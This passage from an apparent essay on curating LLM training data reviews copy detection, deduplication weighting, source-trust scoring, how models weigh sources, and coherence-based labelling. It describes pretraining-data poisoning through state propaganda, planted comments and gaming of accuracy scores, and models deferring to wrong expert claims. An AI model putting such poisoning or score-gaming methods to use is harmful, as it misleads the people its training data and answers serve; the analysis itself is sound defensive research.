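The detector relies on shared false answers, but the same loop determines which answers are false. If enough sources copy an error, it can win the first vote and be treated as true. The copiers then appear to share a correct answer, which is weak evidence of copying. In the example with 100 false answers, relabelling one shared error as true cuts the ratio in favour of copying from 267 to 1.3. The copiers' estimated accuracy also rises, which gives their votes more weight in the next round. Dong and colleagues therefore look for copying from the first round, before any answer has won, and allow for each shared answer being either true or false.

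An algorithm can still detect copying if some of the sources' other shared errors lose. In *Scaling up Copy Detection*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2015) work through an example with ten sources that name the capitals of five American states. Three sources linked by copying give New York City as the capital of New York. After the first round, this answer has a probability of 0.84, while Albany, the true capital, has 0.07. But the same three sources also name Atlantic City as the capital of New Jersey, where Trenton wins easily. Once the algorithm considers Atlantic City almost certainly false, two sources are about 49 times as likely to share it through copying as independently. Albany's probability rises to 0.77 in the second round and 0.94 in the fifth.

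This method might never detect reprints of a leading textbook. A textbook that sets the consensus in its field will agree with the winning answer on most questions, so its copies share few losing answers. The method is better at catching copies of a careless source than copies of an authoritative one, because an authoritative source's mistakes are more likely to be the winning answers.

Copy detection can also be slow. The original detector compares every pair of sources on every question they share, which slowed truth discovery by a factor of ten to a hundred on a dataset with only 55 sources. The 2015 method examines the answers most likely to be false first and skips pairs that share none of them. This reduced the time for copy detection by a factor of a hundred to a thousand, and the method could handle thousands of sources in seconds. A web corpus has vastly more sources, though, and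 somebody must first work out which of their claims answer the same question.

### What training pipelines do with duplicates

An easier method can find reprints without assessing whether their claims are true. Developers of training data routinely search for near-duplicate pages with MinHash, which turns the short word sequences on a page into a compact fingerprint. Pages that share most of their sequences get similar fingerprints, and developers group these pages and keep one from each group. This would find the ten textbook reprints in the ulcer corpus but miss a page that reworded the textbook.

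After removing duplicates, some developers repeat the documents that had them. *K2-V2* (2025), which describes an open language model, follows an earlier dataset in repeating a document more often during training if it had more duplicates, but concedes that duplication is "only an indirect indicator of quality". *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a web dataset covering more than a thousand languages, gives the earlier dataset's original weights. A document with two to five duplicates appears three times, and one with over a thousand appears ten times. At the lowest of these weights, the two ulcer textbooks would count as six pages, and the corpus would favor stress or acid by 8 to 3, up from 4 to 3 after deduplication.

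*FineWeb2* also contains evidence against favouring the most repeated pages. It measured the share of pages that its quality filters removed at each cluster size. In most of the languages examined, the filters removed an above-average share of both the pages that appeared only once and those that appeared most often. *FineWeb2* therefore gave the most weight to the cluster sizes with the lowest removal rates, and models trained on the reweighted text did better on its tests. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), which describes a collection of European Portuguese pages, gives larger clusters more weight but caps the weight for very large ones, which tend to be spam or boilerplate.

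These builders use repetition to find pages that people thought worth keeping, which is a reasonable aim, and none of them claims to measure truth. But a curator who adds claim scores to such a dataset needs to know how its weights already reflect repetition, or the scores will count it a second time.

### Repetition on purpose

Some people publish the same claim many times so that readers, search engines or language models will encounter it often, rather than copying it for their own convenience, as assumed so far.

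The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that has used AI tools to publish millions of articles. *Pravda in the pipeline*, an April 2026 audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, searched Common Crawl for the network's English-language site. It found 37 of the site's articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Even the later figure is only 0.002% of a monthly crawl, which contains about 2 billion pages. Developers also filter Common Crawl before they train on it, so a page in the archive may never reach a model.

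The lab could not test whether a model had learned from the Pravda pages, because most of them are newer than the large open model it used, Llama 3.1 405B. Instead, it tested older material by giving the model the opening sentence of an article. The model completed a 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. The same test failed for Reliable Russian News, a site from another Russian operation, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages, so volume alone was evidently not enough. DFRLab concludes that the Pravda material will almost certainly skew future models' answers on Russian foreign policy. That goes further than these results, but the risk seems real for narrow topics that few other pages discuss.

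Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, have much stronger evidence, from China. They collected about 530,000 government-scripted newspaper articles and about 199,000 articles from an app that teaches official ideology. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset derived from Common Crawl, for documents that shared long stretches of wording with these articles. They found 3.1 million, or 1.64% of the total, which is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%.

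Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news website. Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, described "the same phrasing moving through newspapers, apps, reposts and ordinary web pages" in Rediff's *AI Chatbots Learn From State-Controlled Media* (2026). A claim graph that treated each website as an independent source would count much of this copied text as agreement among ordinary writers. The researchers could recognise the copies because they already had the originals, which a curator often won't have.

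Waight and colleagues tested how such text affects a model by continuing the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, a small open model that had seen little Chinese. When asked in Chinese about China's government, the model trained on 6,400 scripted articles gave a more favourable answer than the original in almost 80% of comparisons. Unscripted state-controlled news and ordinary Chinese web pages had a similar but weaker effect. According to *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*, a page that accompanies the study, the effect spread to other languages, especially those with similar writing systems, such as Japanese.

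A model with more Chinese in its original training data would probably have shifted less. The experiment measured how favourable the answers were, not whether they were false. Commercial models were at least trained on some of this material. When given the first half of a distinctive phrase from state-coordinated media, they completed it 3% to 10% of the time. Messing, another of the researchers, later found substantially higher rates in newer models.

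Giving suspect websites a low accuracy does not protect a claim graph against this much repetition. On a true-or-false claim, a source with an accuracy of 0.51 multiplies the odds by only 1.04, but 350 such sources multiply them by about 1.2 million if the algorithm treats them as independent. Setting their accuracy below one half makes their votes count against whatever they publish, so a propagandist could lower the score of a true claim by repeating it on websites known for lying. Limiting the combined effect of all pages from one origin is safer, but the curator then has to identify the origin.

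Even a reliable record of websites may attribute a claim to the wrong source. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that text planted in public comment sections can reach training corpora. If the graph credits every claim on a page to the website's owner, a stranger's comment counts as the owner's support for the claim. Extraction therefore has to record comments and articles as different sources.

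Copy detection cannot correct for missing sources. Waight and colleagues point out that states both flood the web with their own text and censor criticism of it. A curator who counted all copies of a scripted article as one vote might still find no source that disagrees, because the people who would have disagreed did not publish or a censor deleted what they wrote.

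## Scoring claims by who makes them

Without the copied pages, the sources in the ulcer corpus are almost evenly split. A curator could break the near-tie by weighting sources by their authority. For example, a standard medical textbook seems to deserve more weight than three little-known research teams. "Authority" can mean several things, however, and the curator would have to measure each of them differently.

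Popularity is the amount of attention a source gets, which search engines have long estimated from links. Under PageRank, Google's original ranking method, a page scores highly if many pages link to it, especially high-scoring ones. Reputation is what people who rate sources think of a source, usually recorded as a list of trusted outlets or a rating for each website. Measured accuracy is the share of a source's checkable claims that are true.

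A popular gossip site can be inaccurate, and a small specialist site can be accurate even if nobody has rated it and few pages link to it. In 1985, a leading textbook on the stomach would have scored well on all three measures, because doctors cited it, medical schools assigned it and nearly everything in it was right.

### Knowledge-Based Trust

In *Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015), Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google tried to measure the accuracy of sources across the web. They started with 2.8 billion subject-relation-object triples that 16 programs had extracted from more than 2 billion pages, then ran a version of the truth-discovery loop from the previous section.

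The paper's main addition was a separate layer for the extractors' mistakes. In its example, four pages give Barack Obama's nationality as American, two give it as Kenyan and two don't mention it. Five extractors process the eight pages. If every combination of a page and an extractor counts as a source, 12 sources support the US and 12 support Kenya, partly because the worst extractors report "Kenya" from pages that never mention Kenya. In a one-layer system, the two answers therefore tie, and accurate pages are also marked down for the extractors' errors.

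The two-layer model first estimates whether a page makes a claim. Each extractor has a probability *R* of reporting a claim that is on the page and a probability *Q* of reporting one that isn't. If the extractor reports the claim, the odds that the page makes it are multiplied by *R*/*Q*. If it doesn't, they are multiplied by (1 − *R*)/(1 − *Q*). The best extractor in the example has an *R* of 0.99 and a *Q* of 0.01, so a report from it multiplies the odds by 99 and the lack of one divides them by 99. For the worst extractor, *R* and *Q* are both 0.17, so its reports don't change the odds.

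The second layer estimates which claims are true from the claims that the pages probably make. If every page has an accuracy of 0.6 and there are ten possible wrong answers, each page multiplies the odds of its answer by 15. With four pages against two, the US gets a probability of 0.995. A page's accuracy is then

*A* = Σ*c*ᵢ*t*ᵢ / Σ*c*ᵢ,

where *c*ᵢ is the probability that the page makes claim *i* and *t*ᵢ is the probability that the claim is true. A claim that the extractors probably invented has a small *c*ᵢ and barely affects the page's score.

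This would be useful in a claim graph, where an extractor that drops "may" can make a careful source look unreliable. But the model assumes that the extractors err independently. If all of them drop "may", the first layer will infer that the page makes the stronger claim, and if that claim is false, the model will attribute the error to the page.

Most sources had too few extracted claims for a reliable score. Dong and colleagues found about 119 million pages (under 6%) and 5.6 million websites (about a fifth) with at least five triples that they believed were correctly extracted.

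To test their results, they also needed a list of true and false triples, which they took mainly from Freebase, a curated database of facts. They counted a triple as true if Freebase contained it, and as false if Freebase had only other values for the same subject and relation. They left out triples Freebase had no information on. A correct page therefore scores lower wherever Freebase is wrong or incomplete. If a medical database in 1985 had listed only stress and acid as causes of ulcers, the same procedure would have marked the claim that a bacterium causes them as false.

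Freebase also improved the scores. When every source started with an accuracy of 0.8, adding the second layer, which accounts for extraction errors, reduced the average squared error from 0.131 to 0.105. Starting the two-layer model from each source's agreement with Freebase instead lowered the error to 0.054. The curated starting values therefore helped more than the second layer did. Some of that gain is probably circular, though, because Freebase also supplied most of the answers used for grading.

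### Accuracy and links

On 2,000 randomly chosen websites, accuracy scores and PageRank were almost unrelated. Dong and colleagues picked 100 websites with accuracy scores above 0.9 and checked ten triples from each by hand. They judged 85 of the sites trustworthy, which required at least nine of the ten triples to be true. Only 20 of those had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of 15 well-known gossip sites, 14 had a PageRank in the top 15% of websites, but all 15 had accuracy scores in the bottom half.

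This is good evidence that links are a poor measure of accuracy, but weaker evidence that the accuracy score finds trustworthy sites in general. The hand check covered only sites with high scores, so it would have missed any trustworthy sites with low scores.

The most common reason sites failed the hand check was that too few of their triples stated anything of interest, which was true of twelve sites. On a site about Hindi films, for example, most triples might state that a film is in Hindi. A site can earn a nearly perfect score from claims that nobody disputes, and the formula will then give its disputed claims the same weight. A propagandist could therefore publish thousands of correct football results to give disputed claims on the same site more weight.

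Dong and colleagues also had no way to detect copying across billions of pages, so a site that scraped an accurate site would get a similar score, and the claims it copied would be counted twice.

### How seeds steer ClaimTrust

Qian, Li and Wang (2025), in *ClaimTrust*, adapted PageRank to spread trust through support and contradiction edges instead of links. Their graph joins two documents if a claim in one supports or contradicts a claim in the other. Documents that somebody has already marked as trusted, known as seeds, start with a score of 1. All others start with 0.5. The program then updates every document's score *s* until the scores stop changing:

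*s* = 0.15*b* + 0.85(1 + *P* − *N*)/2.

Here *b* is the document's starting score, *P* is the average score of the documents that support it, and *N* is the average score of those that contradict it. Both averages are weighted by connection strength, and each is 0 if there are no documents to average.

Documents can get a high score just by agreeing with one another. If a group of unseeded documents all support each other and nothing contradicts them, *P* equals *s* and *N* is 0, and solving the equation gives a score of 0.87, whether their claims are true or invented. In the sample output that Qian and colleagues print, the four highest scores are all 0.8696, the same value to four decimal places. However, *P* is an average, not a sum, so two thousand agreeing documents score no higher than two, which gives some protection against mass repetition.

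Qian and colleagues tested the method on 814 political news articles from a dataset of real and fake news. They put 200 questions to a system that retrieves articles and writes an answer, with and without trust scores in the ranking. The expected answer appeared in three of the 200 responses either way. A language model graded the quality of the responses, and the average grade rose from 0.365 to 0.406 with trust scores.

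This result is weak. If a system produces the expected answer three times in 200, either the system is failing or the test is poor, and a higher grade from a language model may reflect style more than truth. Qian and colleagues say that verified articles received higher trust scores than false ones, but they do not give figures for the difference or identify the seeds.

The seeds matter a great deal when the rest of the graph is balanced. Suppose that the two ulcer textbooks support each other, the three bacterium pages support one another, and every page on one side contradicts every page on the other. With equal weights on all the edges, the formula gives these average scores:

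| Seeds | Textbooks | Bacterium pages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One textbook | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Both textbooks | 0.79 | 0.29 |
| All three bacterium pages | 0.29 | 0.79 |

The pages and their claims are the same in every row. Becoming a seed directly adds only 0.075 to a document's score. But raising one textbook's score also raises the other's and lowers the scores of the bacterium pages, which then lower the textbooks' scores less. With both textbooks as seeds, this feedback multiplies the initial advantage by 1/(1 − 0.85), or nearly seven, producing a gap of 0.5. In a graph this evenly balanced, the choice of seeds determines which side scores higher.

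### Textbooks against newcomers

Measured accuracy can lead to the same outcome without any seeds. With equally accurate sources and no copies, the odds in favor of stress or acid were only 7 to 3. Now suppose that the curator gives the two textbooks an accuracy of 0.95 and the three bacterium teams 0.6, and sets aside the two independent works on stress or acid. Each textbook multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.05, or 19, and each bacterium team divides them by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The result is

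19² / 1.5³ ≈ 107,

so the odds are now about 107 to 1 for the wrong answer. If the curator includes the two independent works at 0.6, the odds rise to about 241 to 1. It would take 15 independent teams with an accuracy of 0.6 to outvote the two textbooks.

An accuracy of 0.95 is plausible for a textbook as a whole, since most of its content is settled anatomy and pharmacology, but the calculation wrongly applies that figure to the cause of ulcers. If textbooks were right about disputed causes less than about 65% of the time, the same formula would favour the bacterium. The calculation also treats the textbooks as independent, although they probably relied on much of the same research. If the two books count as one source, the odds fall to less than 6 to 1.

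Dong and colleagues partly solve this problem by defining a source more narrowly. Their system can treat one relation on one website as a source, so a site's dates of birth and places of birth get separate accuracy estimates. A curator could likewise score a textbook's claims about anatomy separately from its claims about causes. But narrower sources have fewer claims to check. In the Google data, 74% of pages produced fewer than five triples, so one version of the system merged small sources into larger ones. Open questions are harder still, because nobody can measure a source's accuracy on them until they are settled.

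### How language models weigh sources

A curator could also give a language model the conflicting claims, along with who made each one, and have it choose between them. Several 2026 studies tested whether models do this sensibly.

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models conflicting facts about invented people, buildings and events, and attributed each fact to an invented source. Eleven of the models favoured both government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. All 13 tended to favour newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers.

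Repetition reversed these preferences. The models favoured a social media user's table of facts over a government source when the prompt contained the table twice, but still favoured the government source when the prompt contained the table once and credited it to two users. They evidently responded more to repeated text than to the number of people who agreed. Telling them to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original preference.

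In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, told them what figure a named, real news site had given, and asked again. They scored each site's reliability with a composite of published ratings, which measures reputation. How much a model changed its answer had a correlation of only 0.03 with the site's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity. Larger and newer models were no better at favouring reliable sites.

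Part of the problem was that the models did not use information they already had. When Ashkinaze and colleagues had them rate each site before answering again, their ratings correlated with the published ones at 0.41. The models' changes of answer then followed their own ratings fairly well (a correlation of 0.46). The most recent models in the study were GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, so the results may understate what current models can do.

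Newer models differ widely in how much a source's record affects which claim they support. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) described two sources that disagreed. One had been right in seven of its eight earlier reports, and the other in four of eight. They asked each model which source had the better record and, separately, which claim to support. Then they swapped the records and asked again. The last column gives the resulting percentage-point change in how often the model chose a given claim.

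| Model | Identified the better source | Effect of swapping records |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 |

Zhang and colleagues did not define a correct choice. But if nothing else distinguishes the two reports, the truth-discovery formula gives odds of 7 to 1 in favor of the better source's claim, so a model that has to choose should switch every time. GPT-6 Sol did so. Qwen3.8-27B could nearly always identify the better source, but its choices did not depend on which source was better.

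The wording of a curator's prompt can change how much a source's record counts. For Qwen3.5-27B, restating the relevant facts at the end of the prompt raised the effect of swapping records from 1.0 to 25.6 points. Setting the facts out as a structured record and adding a rule for weighing them raised it to 64.4 points.

Some models also defer to a source labeled an expert when they have no record of its accuracy. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, added one sentence to multiple-choice questions in five languages and had four models answer without extended reasoning. When the sentence attributed a particular wrong answer to a subject expert, the models switched to that answer on 41.1% of the questions they had previously got right, compared with 12.5% when it attributed the same answer to most people.

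Other versions of the sentence gave the source's accuracy as a number. Gemma 4 31B adopted the wrong answer 1.3% of the time from a source described as 20% accurate and 58.6% of the time from one described as 90% accurate. Qwen3-32B adopted it 26% to 28% of the time, regardless of the stated accuracy.

A good judge should also abandon a trusted source when the evidence contradicts it. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models a report of how often a coin lands heads, from a source described as 95% or 55% accurate, then showed them actual tosses. An ideal observer would discount the report from the start and drop it once the tosses contradicted it. Of six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, only Qwen3-32B did both.

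These weaknesses would carry over into a claim graph. If the model judging the claims favours popular sources, and the graph also weights those sources by reputation, the final score counts their standing twice.

### When deference pays

Trusting experts is often reasonable, because expertise is evidence. In the multiple-choice test, accuracy was 49.9% when the added sentence was irrelevant, 84.9% when an expert had supposedly chosen the right answer, and 30.0% when the expert had supposedly chosen a wrong one. At these rates, adding the expert's opinion would raise overall accuracy as long as the expert was right more than about 36% of the time. Real experts should easily manage that on most questions in their field, so even models that too readily accept an expert's mistakes could gain from hearing experts.

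Source weights can also work much better than counting. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) compares ways for an AI agent to store conflicting statements. Weighting statements by reliability scored 100 when the weights matched how trustworthy the sources were. Keeping the latest statement scored 74.3, and keeping the most frequent one scored 48.2. But when every statement had the same weight, the weighted method scored 67.1, slightly below keeping the latest, and it hurt results when confident statements were wrong.

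A curator has few alternatives to scoring claims by their source. Nobody can test a billion claims by experiment, and looking a claim up mostly means consulting other sources. If a textbook with an accuracy of 0.95 contradicts a new source with an accuracy of 0.6, and both figures apply to the question, the textbook is right about 93% of the time, so always siding with the new source would add many errors to the training data.

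Deference becomes less useful as the judge gets better. Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, worked out when a model gains by reconsidering a yes-or-no answer. Suppose that it is right on a share *a* of questions, and that after hearing an objection it changes a share *h* of its right answers and a share *b* of its wrong ones. Its accuracy changes by (1 − *a*)*b* − *ah*, so it gains only if

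*b*/*h* > *a*/(1 − *a*).

Tang and Lin gave five models 1,989 questions about medicine, science and law, each with a passage of evidence, and then told them that an assistant specialised in the subject disagreed. Accuracy fell in all five, by 1.9 to 16.1 percentage points. To improve its accuracy by changing answers, a model that is right 90% of the time must be more than nine times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. In a smaller test of newer models, only Claude Opus 4.8 was selective enough to avoid a loss.

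The test put experts at a disadvantage, because the specialist always disagreed with the model and so was wrong whenever the model was right. If the model was 90% accurate, the "expert" was right only 10% of the time. Much of the loss in accuracy also came from the disagreement itself. Attributing an objection to an expert, rather than leaving it anonymous, changed accuracy by between −5.2 and +2.4 points. The results are therefore better evidence that models handle objections badly than that they should ignore experts.

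Expertise is narrow, which is the stronger argument against general deference. Ashkinaze and colleagues note that Drugs.com is more credible about drugs than about films, but that nobody has such ratings for every combination of source and claim. Schuster and colleagues cite a 1951 experiment in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. A fixed ranking of newspapers above individuals would have rated *Pravda* higher.

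A trusted source's few errors can also matter more than its many correct claims. Most of what a stomach textbook got right in 1985 appeared in plenty of other places, so a model would have learned it anyway. The model could have learned something new about the cause of ulcers from the three pages on the bacterium, but the textbook's good record counted against them. A curator can limit the damage by capping the accuracy assigned to any source. With a cap of 0.8, the odds against the bacterium would fall from 107:1 to less than 5:1. But a careful textbook would then count for little more than a fairly good website, even on the many subjects where the textbook deserves its reputation.

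## Scoring claims by how well they fit together

Repetition and authority both depend on who makes a claim. A curator can also ignore the sources and score a claim by how well it fits with the rest of the graph. People judge claims this way when they distrust a story that clashes with much of what they know, and the graph's edges already record such clashes.

### Arguments that survive attack

*On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) presents a theory of which arguments to accept, in a form that a computer can apply. An argumentation framework is a list of arguments and a record of which ones attack which. The method does not depend on what the arguments are about.

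A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks another. It defends an argument if, for every attacker of that argument, some member attacks the attacker. A set is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members, so a person who held exactly those arguments could answer every objection to them. A cautious curator would accept only the grounded extension. The curator would build it by accepting every argument that nothing attacks, then every argument that the accepted ones defend, and repeating until nothing new qualifies.

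Three arguments from the ulcer dispute show how this works:

- A: Bacteria cause ulcers, because all 13 patients with duodenal ulcers carried them.
- B: The bacteria must have got into the samples afterwards, because nothing can live in stomach acid.
- C: Bacteria can live in the stomach, because Marshall swallowed some and his stomach became inflamed.

B attacks A, and C attacks B. Nothing attacks C, so the curator accepts it and rejects B. The curator also accepts A, because C defends it. Without C, the curator would accept B and reject A. The curator would also reject A if the graph included the sceptical doctor's earlier objection that the bacteria arrived after the ulcers formed, since nobody had a good answer to that until the antibiotic trial. That result fits the evidence available in 1985 fairly well.

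Twelve copies of an objection have no more effect here than one, which protects the graph against mass repetition. But a single objection can defeat a claim if nobody has answered it. Many crank objections to settled facts go unanswered on the web, so a curator would have to judge the objections too.

Plain contradiction edges cause another problem because they are symmetric. If "acid causes ulcers" and "a bacterium causes ulcers" attack each other, each is admissible alone, and the grounded extension contains neither. In a graph whose only attacks are mutual contradictions, a curator using the grounded extension would accept only the claims that no other claim contradicts and leave the rest undecided.

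Weighted variants can give a verdict. Suppose that a graph from 1985 contains three claims with these invented confidence scores:

- Nothing lives in stomach acid: 0.6
- Acid causes ulcers: 0.6
- A stomach bacterium causes ulcers: 0.9

Suppose also that a classifier has marked the bacterium claim as contradicting each of the other two. In one variant, an attack fails if its target is stronger than the attacker. Both attacks on the bacterium claim then fail, its own attacks succeed, and it stands alone. Another variant gives each attack a weight and lets the curator disregard attacks up to some total weight. A third gives each claim a graded strength *s*, equal to its starting score *w* reduced by the strength of its attackers:

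*s* = *w* / (1 + sum of the attackers' strengths).

Solving this for all three claims gives 0.5 for the bacterium and 0.4 for each of its rivals.

### Keeping the heaviest consistent set

A constraint solver looks for the best consistent set of claims as a whole. *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) used one to correct a question-answering model's answers. The model answered yes-or-no questions about 85 animals and plants, and each answer became a belief weighted by the model's confidence. The researchers added weighted rules such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail". The solver then chose which beliefs to call true to minimise the total weight of overruled answers and broken rules. This is a weighted MaxSAT problem, for which efficient solvers exist.

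For example, the model had classified a pine as both a plant and a vertebrate, which violates a rule. Dropping "plant" would have conflicted with other beliefs, such as that a pine is a tree, so the solver dropped "vertebrate". Across the whole test, F1 rose from 69.3 to 85.8, and the share of applicable rules that the beliefs satisfied rose from 72.5% to 96.0%.

That is a large gain, but the test favoured the method. People had checked that the rules were correct, whereas a claim graph's edges come from a fallible classifier. Kassner and colleagues had also used the rules to work out many of the test's correct answers, so enforcing the rules was bound to help.

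On the three ulcer claims, the same kind of solver wrongly drops the bacterium claim, which has the best support. If the contradictions carry enough weight that the solver never keeps two claims that conflict, it can keep either the bacterium claim, with a weight of 0.9, or the other two, with a combined weight of 1.2, and it picks the higher total. A similar error occurred in BeliefBank, where the model's answer that a rat is not a cat was correct, but the solver reversed it because many weak clues, such as that rats have tails and catch mice, together outweighed one strong rule.

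The mistake comes partly from adding confidences. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) describes a related system, ConCoRD, that multiplies odds. A belief with probability *p* contributes a factor of *p*/(1 − *p*), so 0.9 becomes 9 and 0.6 becomes 1.5. The two weaker claims have combined odds of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, well below the bacterium claim's 9.

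Multiplying odds makes more sense if the scores are independent probabilities. Before considering the contradictions, the chance that the bacterium claim is true and the other two are false is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. The chance of the reverse is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036, a quarter as much. Multiplying odds gives the same ratio, because the other two claims have combined odds of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, a quarter of the bacterium claim's odds of 9.

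Even so, six contradicting claims at 0.6 would outweigh one at 0.9, because 1.5⁶ is about 11.4. An established theory easily contains six claims, and the number extracted depends on how finely the extractor splits the text. In the comparison described earlier, one extraction method produced almost four times as many claims as another from the same answers. Changing the extractor could therefore reverse the solver's decision.

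A wrong edge can matter as much as a wrong weight. The acid and bacterium claims are, strictly speaking, compatible, so the contradiction edge between them is an error. Without it, even the solver that adds confidences would have produced an excellent result for 1985, keeping both claims for a total of 1.5 and dropping only "Nothing lives in stomach acid".

ConCoRD finds its edges with an entailment classifier, as a claim graph would. In one illustration, a model's first choice for the capital of both Georgia and Afghanistan is Tbilisi. The classifier marks these answers as conflicting, and the solver changes the answer for Afghanistan to Kabul, the model's second choice. On the BeliefBank questions, ConCoRD raised one model's F1 from 0.831 to 0.914, while the hand-checked rules raised it only to 0.862. On questions about photographs, where people had verified the test set, it raised accuracy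 by 5 percentage points for one model and 2 for another. The photograph results are probably a better guide to what a curator could expect.

Mitchell and colleagues also had to correct a bias against claims with many consequences. If a claim entails twenty others and the model wrongly rejects three of those, rejecting the original claim too may give the best overall score. Their correction gives extra credit when a claim and its consequence are both true. They used questions with known answers to decide how much weight to give consistency relative to the model's own confidence, and some weightings worked badly regardless of the other settings.

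### Labelling training data by coherence

Internal Coherence Maximization, or ICM, applies a coherence test directly to training data. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, designed it to label examples without any human judgements. Each example is a statement for a pretrained model to mark true or false, such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B". ICM looks for the set of labels *D* with the highest score

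*U*(*D*) = *αP*(*D*) − *I*(*D*).

*P* measures mutual predictability. For each example, the model estimates the probability of that example's label given all the other examples and their labels, and *P* is the sum of the logarithms of those probabilities. *I* counts logical inconsistencies, such as marking two different answers to one maths problem as correct. The number *α* sets the balance between the two terms.

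Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM starts with about eight random labels and improves them step by step. It picks an example, gives it the label the model rates most probable given the other labels, and fixes any contradictions this creates. It keeps the change if *U* rises. If *U* falls by *d*, it still keeps the change with probability *e*^(−*d*/*T*), where *T* shrinks during the search. Early on, this helps the search escape a poor set of labels.

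Logical consistency alone is not enough to choose between sets of labels. Wen and colleagues give an example with four statements: honesty is more harmless than lying, writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on tests of the code, and the reverse of each. Labeling the first two true and their reverses false is consistent, but so is the opposite labeling. ICM chooses the first only because it is more predictable under the pretrained model.

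The results were very good. The table shows the accuracy of Llama models after fine-tuning on labels from different sources. The reference labels are the correct answers, except on Alpaca, where they are the judgements of individual human annotators.

| Task | ICM labels | Reference labels | GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 90.9% | 92.0% | 81.9% |
| GSM8K (checking maths solutions) | 77.0% | 78.1% | 75.1% |
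| Alpaca (choosing the better response) | 68.0% | 65.5% | 65.2% |
| Predicting a blogger's gender | 79.7% | 80.5% | 77.0% |

The TruthfulQA result matters most for a claim graph, because the test consists of falsehoods that many people repeat. Coherence apparently helped the model reject them. But these misconceptions are famous, and many web articles debunk them. The researchers also could not rule out that Llama had seen the test during pretraining.

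They then labelled 5,000 pairs of responses with ICM and used them to train a version of Claude Sonnet 4 as an assistant. On average it matched an assistant trained with Anthropic's own human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on maths and code. Another reward model did the scoring, so the result is evidence of good behaviour by Anthropic's standards but weaker evidence about truth.

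Wen and colleagues also built a task that ICM was sure to fail. They defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, and ICM did no better than chance because nothing the model had learned about good poems would lead to that rule. When they removed the consistency term in another test on Alpaca, ICM almost always gave every example the same label, which made the labels perfectly predictable but useless.

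### Where the signal comes from

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, explain why such methods can work without labels. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of their joint probability under a model, so more coherent answers take fewer bits to encode using that model. In their example, mustard is the most likely named sauce for burgers and ketchup for fries, each at 35%, while mayonnaise is 30% likely for each food. But people who use mayonnaise use it for both, so that pair has a probability of 30%, compared with 17.5% for mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries. Coherence can therefore favour answers that are less likely individually.

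The pretrained model in effect already contains the correct labels, because it was trained on an enormous amount of text by people who knew the answers. Qiu and colleagues prove that a lower bound on accuracy is highest when the model's probabilities are as close as possible to the process that generates the correct answers. They add that the best lower bound need not mean the best method in practice. Still, the theorem suggests that coherence should fail when the model's probabilities are far from that process. For a model pretrained on the medicine of 1985, the acid theory's claims would be highly predictable from one another, and ICM would probably label them true.

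More optimisation does not always help either. In a test on school maths problems, a small model's accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds, but runs peaked at an average of 45.9% about halfway through. Picking out each run's best round exaggerates the later decline. An earlier version of the procedure sometimes settled on a narrow set of answers that fitted together well but were often wrong.

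Coherence did catch some deliberate falsehoods. Qiu and colleagues asked GPT-5 for honest solutions to hard maths problems and for wrong but convincing ones, then had a model with only 0.6 billion parameters score them. When the small model judged the solutions directly, it gave the deceptive ones higher probabilities. When the researchers instead measured how much related solutions helped it predict one another, the honest ones scored higher. This is encouraging for curators who cannot check every claim. However, unrelated tricks in different solutions would fit together badly, and a liar with a consistent false theory might score higher.

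### Coherent from whose point of view?

Several incompatible sets of labels can each be coherent. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) used ICM to infer how people from different countries and American political parties would answer survey questions. Given the inferred answers as examples, a model predicted the majority answer to new questions 71.7% of the time on the international survey and 81.9% on the American one. With real survey answers as examples, it scored 71.2% and 81.0%.

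This is a useful way to represent groups that disagree, but the same procedure can produce a coherent set of Democratic labels and a coherent set of Republican ones. When the two sets differ on a fact, a curator can't tell from the coherence score which is right. The inferred examples also did not significantly improve predictions for Nigeria or Russia, and they made predictions worse for Brazil.

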